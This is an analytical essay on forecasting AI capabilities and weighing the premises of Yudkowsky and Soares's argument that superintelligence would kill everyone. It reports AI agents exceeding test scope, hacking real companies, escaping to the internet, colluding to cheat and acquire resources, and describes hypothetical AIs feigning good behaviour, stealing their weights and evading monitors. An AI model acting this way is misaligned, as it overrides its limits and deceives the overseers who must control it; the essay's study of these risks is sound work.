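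The growth rate of AI time horizons is easier to measure than the horizons themselves. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could make each horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. A model's horizon can therefore grow from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

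The horizon applies to tasks like those METR used, which mostly have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. In the November update, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of these tests useful. A forecaster who expected a model with a one-week horizon to do a week of any office job would be extrapolating to tasks on which nobody had measured its ability.

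### 372 of about 4,000 problems

OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 is a simple example of a success rate for a class of problems. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) says the company sorted the papers into 372 groups of results. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) describes these results as solutions to open problems or substantial progress on them, almost all from a single prompt.

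That is a success rate of about 9 per cent. If OpenAI gave the same model another 1,000 problems of the same kind, a forecaster could expect results on about 93, without knowing which ones or what arguments the model would use. With 4,000 trials, chance hardly affects the estimate. It is uncertain mainly because somebody chose the first 4,000 problems, and the next ones might not be of the same kind.

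### When a model fails, does it fail the same way?

The success rate leaves open what happens in the other cases. A model with the wrong target should fail consistently, while one that steers poorly should fail in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the difference by having models answer each question repeatedly and splitting the error in two:

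error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all questions:

incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error.

It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average. Suppose a model writes a program many times, and each version scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it doesn't.

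| Programs that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Hägele and colleagues used this squared error for coding. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities the model gave each option, and two other error measures led to similar results.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety. They generally collected at least 30 samples per question, each with a different random seed.

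Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions were also harder, so Hägele and colleagues split the samples for each science question and coding task at the median length. The longer half was substantially more incoherent, although both halves scored similarly. Giving models a larger reasoning budget had a much smaller effect, slightly reducing incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

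Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their errors were also more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were less consistent or about as consistent, but this trend was noisy.

When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. If bias² and variance start out equal, averaging nine answers reduces incoherence from 50 to 10 per cent. An agent acting in the world can rarely do this, because it can't go back and act again from the same starting point.

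In another experiment, they trained networks to imitate an optimizer. The optimizer moved a point step by step to the minimum of

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

a long, narrow bowl with its lowest point at b. The networks learned to predict each step as a string of digits, and then had to continue from their own predictions. Incoherence rose with every step. Larger networks came closer to the minimum, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. They expect the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

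There are several objections to drawing that conclusion:

- **Improvement can raise the score.** In the table, incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model becomes more "incoherent" simply by passing more often. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a model can have fewer errors and higher incoherence. Their comparison of long and short attempts partly answers the objection, because the scores in the two halves were similar.
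- **Bias need not come from a goal.** A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question may just have learned a false fact. The experiments measure how consistent errors are, and most of them gave the models little opportunity to pursue a goal of their own.
- **The tasks had the right target built in.** Hägele and colleagues accept that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve. They conclude that research on badly chosen rewards becomes more important.
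- **Rarity proves little.** They argue that optimizers make up a vanishingly small share of all possible dynamical systems, so a network is unlikely to be one without considerable effort. Working cars are rare in the same way, but engineers build them, and developers put considerable effort into training.

The models are also outdated. They all predate GPT-6 Astra, and the trend with size comes from a family whose largest model has 32 billion weights. Repeating the measurement on a current model would show how it fails. We can forecast the mistake itself if the model makes the same one every time. If most of the error is variance, we can forecast only how often the model will fail, but trying again is likely to help.

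### How far current agents pursue a goal

A model may also fail because it doesn't use the ability it has. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, most models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did worse on whole tasks than their results on the parts implied. The shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts meant to motivate the model changed it only moderately. Multiplying a model's success rates on the parts would therefore tend to overestimate its success rate on the whole task.

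*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied an agent that had to cross a grid to reach a goal. The agent did worse on harder grids, but about as well when the researchers altered a grid without making it harder. The researchers could also decode a rough map from the agent's internal activity, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves broadly agreed with this map. This is better evidence that the agent was steering toward the goal than success alone, but it comes from a small artificial world where the researchers chose the goal.

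### Searching now or reusing past searches

Suppose one driver plans each trip with a map, and another has memorized which way to turn at every intersection between his house and the airport. Both normally reach the airport, and the second doesn't have to stop to think. If a bridge on the way closes, the first finds another route, but the second still follows his memorized turns to the closed bridge.

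Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, described this difference in a 2022 post, *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimizer searches for a good answer each time it meets a situation s:

a(s) = the action a with the highest estimated value U(s, a).

An amortized optimizer has learned a function f from many situations and their answers, and given a situation s, it computes f(s). The computation for searching is done during training and serves all later uses. But training makes f accurate on average only over situations like those it covered, and nothing in the procedure ensures that f(s) is a good answer in other situations.

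Amortized answers can be very good. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to predict Stockfish's evaluations of positions from ten million chess games. Without searching ahead, the network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess. In completely won positions, it sometimes failed to make progress because it rated many moves about equally good and chose each move separately. The researchers had to add a rule that let Stockfish choose in such cases.

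The network that imitated an optimizer in the Hot Mess study was also amortized in this sense. It learned from a real optimizer's steps, and each error could carry it to a point unlike those in its training data. A real optimizer at the same point would measure the slope again and correct its course. The growing variance is therefore good evidence about networks that copy another system's steps, but weaker evidence about networks that developers train directly to reach the minimum.

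A current language model that answers immediately relies on what training stored in its weights. A reasoning model can also search by proposing an approach, checking it, abandoning it and trying another, although it learned how to search in training. This may partly explain why o3 could do so much more than GPT-4o at about the same loss.

A forecaster can look for signs of run-time search by giving the system more time. Chess engines get stronger when they examine more positions, but a network that computes f(s) once gives the same answer however much time it has. The forecaster can also change a condition that stayed fixed throughout training. Moving the coin showed that the agent that ran past it had, in effect, memorized a direction. If a system has passed only tests that resemble its training, the forecaster should predict further success only on similar tasks.

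## Worked case: AI more capable than people

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that if any group builds an artificial superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They define superintelligence as AI that beats every human at almost every mental task. They do not predict when or how people would die.

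Yudkowsky and Soares defend their prediction by comparing AI to a chess engine. On the book's website, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* explains that people can't predict Stockfish's moves but can easily predict that it will win, and applies the same reasoning to AI that acts in the real world. The visitor in the car knew what his friend wanted, and could assume that his friend knew the city and could plan a drive. Nobody knows a future AI in this way, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to give arguments about what it will aim for, how competent it will be and how well its abilities will suit its surroundings.

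### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares divide forecasts into easy calls and hard calls. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* quotes them on one kind of easy call: if physics allows an invention, somebody will probably make it eventually. The date is a hard call. The web page *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* points out that the physicist Leo Szilard warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have added that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. The same page notes that forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 when asked in 2022, and in 2033 when asked in 2023.

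AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes loss of control over superhuman AI as the one easy call in the book. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate an easy call with a lottery ticket, in a passage quoted in Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* Nobody knows which numbers will come up, but anyone can predict that your ticket will lose.

We can easily predict that a lottery ticket will lose and that Stockfish will win at chess, but for different reasons. If players pick six numbers out of 49, only one of the 13,983,816 combinations wins, so a ticket will almost certainly lose without anyone steering the draw. Most sequences of chess moves would not win, but Stockfish wins because it selects its moves. The forecast of extinction needs both kinds of reasoning. It combines the claim that an AI's target won't suit us, because few of the possible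 targets would, with the claim that the AI will reach its target, as Stockfish does. The first claim would fail if somebody had steered the AI towards a target that suits us, and the second if the AI started at a severe enough disadvantage, like Stockfish without most of its pieces.

### The premises

1. A sufficiently capable AI will steer toward some target.
2. That target will probably not be ours.
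3. If the AI comes into conflict with people, it will win.
4. A forecaster can therefore call the outcome without knowing the method.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a shorter statement of MIRI's case, lists similar steps. The argument also needs a step between the second and the third to show that a wrong target leads to conflict. For this step, MIRI relies on instrumental convergence, which Gallow found to hold only in part.

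In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander puts MIRI's probability of extinction at about 95 to 99 per cent and his own below 25 per cent. If extinction requires four steps (the AI steers towards a target, the target is wrong, conflict follows, and the AI wins), each step needs a probability of nearly 99 per cent, given the steps before it, for the overall probability to reach 95 per cent. At 80 per cent for each step, the overall probability is 41 per cent. At 50 per cent, it is 6 per cent, which is still a large risk of everyone dying. Alexander makes a similar point about critics who argue from a chain of uncertain delays. He says it is hard to choose probabilities for the delays that leave less than a 5 or 10 per cent chance of disaster within a decade.

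### Premise 1: it will steer

Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" in the sense that the chess engine Stockfish wants to win. It defends its pieces, lays traps and exploits its opponent's mistakes. Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that they think training a mind to succeed also trains it to want. Training on long tasks favours whatever gets past obstacles, and companies can make money from agents that get past them.

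They also doubt that building an AI that only makes predictions would avoid the problem. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the book's website, gives the example of an AI that needs an experiment to improve its theory of physics. If it finds halfway through that the apparatus needs stronger magnets, it has to change its plan and get them. The page also cites the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which states roughly that anything pursuing some outcomes over others either wastes opportunities or behaves as if it had probabilities and a utility function. But the theorem doesn't restrict what the utility function is about. An AI that cares only about finishing its present task satisfies it as well as one with plans for the next century, so evidence for lasting goals has to come from what training produces.

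Capable systems may have no stable target. The Hot Mess study found that models' errors became less consistent on longer tasks, which suggests their failures would be more like accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology engineer, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get superhuman results from many separate services, each with a bounded task such as designing a chip, without building any agent with long-term goals.

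Defenders of the premise can answer that customers pay for reliability, so developers have a strong incentive to remove inconsistent errors. This is a better reply to the Hot Mess study than to Drexler, because if bounded services do most of the valuable work, developers have less reason to build an agent with long-term goals. Somebody may still build one, and the book's thesis is about what happens if anyone does.

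### Premise 2: the target will not be ours

According to the same page, two minds will make similar predictions if both predict very well, but they may steer toward different outcomes even if both steer very well. To see why the predictions converge, suppose the sky is blue on 80 per cent of days, and a predictor's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Its average score is −0.50 if it gives blue 80 per cent, −0.53 if it gives 70 and −0.54 if it gives 90. Training on this score therefore pushes every predictor toward 80 per cent.

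Nobody has a simple measure of whether an AI is pursuing the outcomes people want, at least not one the AI couldn't learn to game. More computing power may correct an AI's false beliefs about the world, but it won't correct its goals. Two opposing generals can be equally skilled and have the same map, yet still want different outcomes.

The book's main example of training that missed its target is natural selection, which produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. Alexander retells the book's stories about Mink, an imaginary chatbot that is trained to keep users engaged and later becomes superintelligent. In the simplest story, Mink puts people in cages and makes them chat with it all day. In the next, it prefers artificial chat partners and kills everyone. In a third, it finds that strings of odd text set off its sense of engagement more strongly than any conversation, much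 as opioids affect people. In every version, Mink behaves well until it is powerful enough to act on these preferences, because good behaviour keeps its makers happy. So its makers can't tell from its behaviour which Mink they have.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, criticized the part of such arguments that treats the outcome as a random draw in a 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They were responding to the claim that training will probably produce an AI that only pretends to be helpful, because many more goals would lead an AI to pretend than to be sincere. By the same reasoning, they said, neural networks should be unable to generalize. Suppose a network has been trained to sort pictures into two kinds and is then given 100 new ones. All 2¹⁰⁰ ways of labelling these are compatible with the training data, and only about one in 65 quadrillion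 gets at least 90 pictures right. Networks often do that well because training doesn't pick a labelling at random.

Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, replied that one should count the settings of a network's weights instead of its possible behaviours. More settings produce simple patterns than complicated ones, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalize. Counting goals can't settle the remaining question, which is whether sincere helpfulness is simpler for a network to represent than pretence in the service of some other goal.

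Belrose and Pope's criticism removes one reason to expect a wrong target, but it doesn't show that training will produce the right one. In CoinRun, an intermediate case, training ruled out almost every goal the agent could have had, but the agent still ended up with a wrong one from the few that remained.

Kraus also doubts the comparison with evolution because AI developers can monitor training, pause it to check the results and add test cases, while no engineer did this for natural selection. Developers may even be able to use today's AI to help align the next generation, and repeat the process. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to test safely is in a different situation from one that could kill everyone, so methods that worked on the first may fail on the second. Adler, in a review that shares the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stresses that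 they don't think alignment is impossible, only that people may not get a second try. Kraus finds no good reason in the book to expect such a sharp change. If abilities grow gradually, each generation may be similar enough to the last for earlier lessons to still apply.

A recent test provides some evidence of how closely current models keep to what people intend. The UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and some of the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organizations.

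In four other incidents, Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during tests in which they had been told there was no internet connection. These are weaker evidence of a wrong target, because the models had false information about where they were. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found no other cases as serious. The rate across all those transcripts probably understates how often models cause this kind of harm when they have the chance, because a first scan flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for possible internet access, and the rest probably gave the models little opportunity to cause it.

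OpenAI's agents went further. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report that the agents got out onto the internet in May and began hacking other companies in July, and that groups of them coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. Such incidents show that capable models sometimes pursue a task by means their developers would forbid, but not that any model has a lasting goal that would lead it to kill people.

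### Premise 3: it would win

Chimpanzees are physically stronger than people, but people have power over them. *AI can win a conflict against us* argues that people would still defeat chimpanzees if there were as many of them as humans and they all banded together. Yudkowsky and Soares compare war against a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. They add that the switches in computer chips work far faster than neurons, and that an AI could copy itself within minutes.

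In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that even AIs only about as capable as people could defeat humanity by matching it in numbers and resources. He estimated that the computing power used to train the first such AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year.

A common objection is that the world isn't a closed game. In chess, the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and ratings summarize huge numbers of games. We have no such rating for estimating how likely an AI that is superhuman at mathematics would be to win a conflict with a government. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* sets out the related argument that unpredictability limits what extra intelligence can achieve. If small errors in a forecast double every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times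 more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days.

But a system that can correct its course, like Touchette and Lloyd's controller or a driver on the way to the airport, doesn't need to predict that far ahead. Unpredictability therefore matters most for plans that allow few corrections, such as a single surprise attack.

People would also start with large advantages, since they control the power stations, the chip factories and the off switches. Leela's odds games showed that skill can overcome a handicap, but the time limit makes a great difference. KataGo lost to a much weaker program that had practised against a copy of it, and people can likewise study copies of an AI. But a superintelligence could also search for people's weaknesses and hide the conflict until it expected to win.

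#### Many AIs instead of one

Robin Hanson doubts that a single AI would ever get so far ahead. In 2014 he wrote, in a passage quoted in the wiki article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, that he found it hard to accept a "local explosion", in which one project with a tiny share of the world's resources quickly overtakes everyone else. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, collected in a book by the two of them, he imagined a company called UberTool that is seeking investment. It has found a set of tools useful for improving one another and plans to keep improving them in secret until it can take over the world. An investor would want very strong evidence before believing this, and Hanson asked why a project to build AI should need less. Yudkowsky answered that the company's engineers would still have ordinary human brains, while an AI could improve the system that makes the improvements.

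If many AIs have similar abilities, they may be able to check one another. Drexler argued in 2022 that people could give a problem to several AIs with different training and limited information, and have other AIs look for flaws in the answers. If ten monitors each have an even chance of noticing a plot, and their failures are independent, all ten will miss it once in 1,024 cases. Ten copies with the same blind spot will all miss it half the time.

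Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AIs to cooperate with one another and exclude people, because people won't know how to keep any AI on their side. The OpenAI incidents show that some agents can coordinate against their developers' wishes. Drexler would try to prevent this by varying how agents are trained and limiting how they communicate, so the incidents are better evidence against using many similar agents than against his design.

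#### Physical and social bottlenecks

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They point out that electricity took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganize work. Many experiments also take time, no matter how clever the experimenter is. If a new drug needs three years of research and seven of trials, doing the research instantly would shorten the process from ten years to seven.

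Kraus describes the reply that a superintelligence would learn more from existing data, rely on simulations and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. It also wouldn't have to wait for customers or regulators to approve its actions. Kraus still thinks inventing something like microscopic self-replicating factories could be hard, especially for an AI that is only moderately superhuman.

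Bottlenecks mainly affect when the outcome happens, which Yudkowsky and Soares already consider hard to predict. They can also change the outcome if people use the delay to notice what is happening and stop it.

### Premise 4: calling the outcome without the method

Critics often ask how an AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a story about an AI named Sable, which steals its own weights, gets access to biology laboratories, starts a pandemic and later covers the Earth with power plants. *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, explains that the story isn't a prediction, since any particular path is improbable, but that many paths end in human extinction.

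That reasoning is sound up to a point. A story with ten steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of following from the last, has less than a 3 per cent chance of coming true. Twenty such stories, no two of which could happen together, would have a combined chance of about 56 per cent. But the stories may share a step. If every story needs the AI to copy itself out of the company's computers unnoticed, and the chance of that is 10 per cent, the total can't exceed 10 per cent however many stories there are.

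When a forecast comes with a story, critics can also attack the story. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario that Alexander helped write, an AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and drones kill the survivors. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes this ending under the heading "Really? Really?" and notes that 2027 is only weeks away. But the scenario doesn't place the killings in 2027. An implausible ending is a good reason to doubt the story, but only a weak reason to doubt that an AI would find some way to win.

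The Sable story has similar weaknesses. Kraus finds it unrealistic that Sable's developers do no real safety testing and that nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague, even though Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis. By 2026, outside groups such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute were already testing frontier models and publishing the results. The story is still useful for planning, because people could strengthen each obstacle that Sable gets past.

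"I cannot say how" is sometimes a good answer. An amateur playing Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, can't say how he will lose, but he can still expect to lose because he knows Carlsen's record and has seen other amateurs lose. If Carlsen had only his king, that answer would not be good enough, because no sequence of moves could win him the game. It is therefore fair to ask whether an AI has any way to win. Describing one feasible path is enough to answer, even if the AI would probably choose another.

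The answer "It will be cleverer than you" makes a forecast impossible to refute when it replaces evidence about the AI's target, competence or surroundings. Suppose a critic says that an AI couldn't build weapons without weeks of laboratory work that people would notice. The answer assumes that cleverness can overcome this obstacle, which is what the critic disputes. Evidence that people often fail to notice such work would be a proper reply.

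### What would count against the forecast

The thesis would be false if someone built a superintelligence with current methods and people survived. But the forecast has no date, so each year without disaster does little to refute it, and defenders could always say that the AI wasn't superintelligent. They should therefore say beforehand which abilities would count as superintelligence. They can also name observations that could be made before then and should make them less confident.

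| Premise | What would count against it | Why the test is difficult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It will steer | Agents get much better at long tasks but don't look for ways round new obstacles | Developers may train them to do so later |
| The target will not be ours | As models improve, they keep doing what people intended even when another target would pay better and they don't know they are being watched | Models may recognize tests |
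| It would win | In realistic exercises, well-defended institutions keep stopping AIs that beat people at the separate skills involved | Nobody can safely stage the whole conflict |

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers can test this prediction early. A large and lasting AI advantage at either task would support the third premise, and the lack of one would count somewhat against it.

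If an observation would raise a forecast, its absence should lower it, as Yudkowsky himself argued in a 2007 post, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Suppose someone gives the second premise a 60 per cent chance of being true, and thinks serious incidents like those of 2026 had a 90 per cent chance of occurring if it is true and a 60 per cent chance if it is false. The incidents should raise his estimate to 69 per cent, but a quiet year should have lowered it to 27 per cent. If he says good behaviour by today's models proves nothing because dangerous AI will be so different, he can't treat their bad behaviour as strong confirmation.

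### METR's reviews

Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that severe, pervasive misalignment in its own models is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that if it had, catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The report lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

METR published its assessment of this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that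 its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. They described their review as relatively lightweight because it relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither.

The review is therefore evidence that the July models couldn't have won a conflict, but it leaves the second premise largely open. It will also become less reassuring as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

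Later forecasts need better measurements than these. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims that an outsider could clearly refute. When a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training has changed its aims or taught it to pass the test. The third premise has a measurement problem too. Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.
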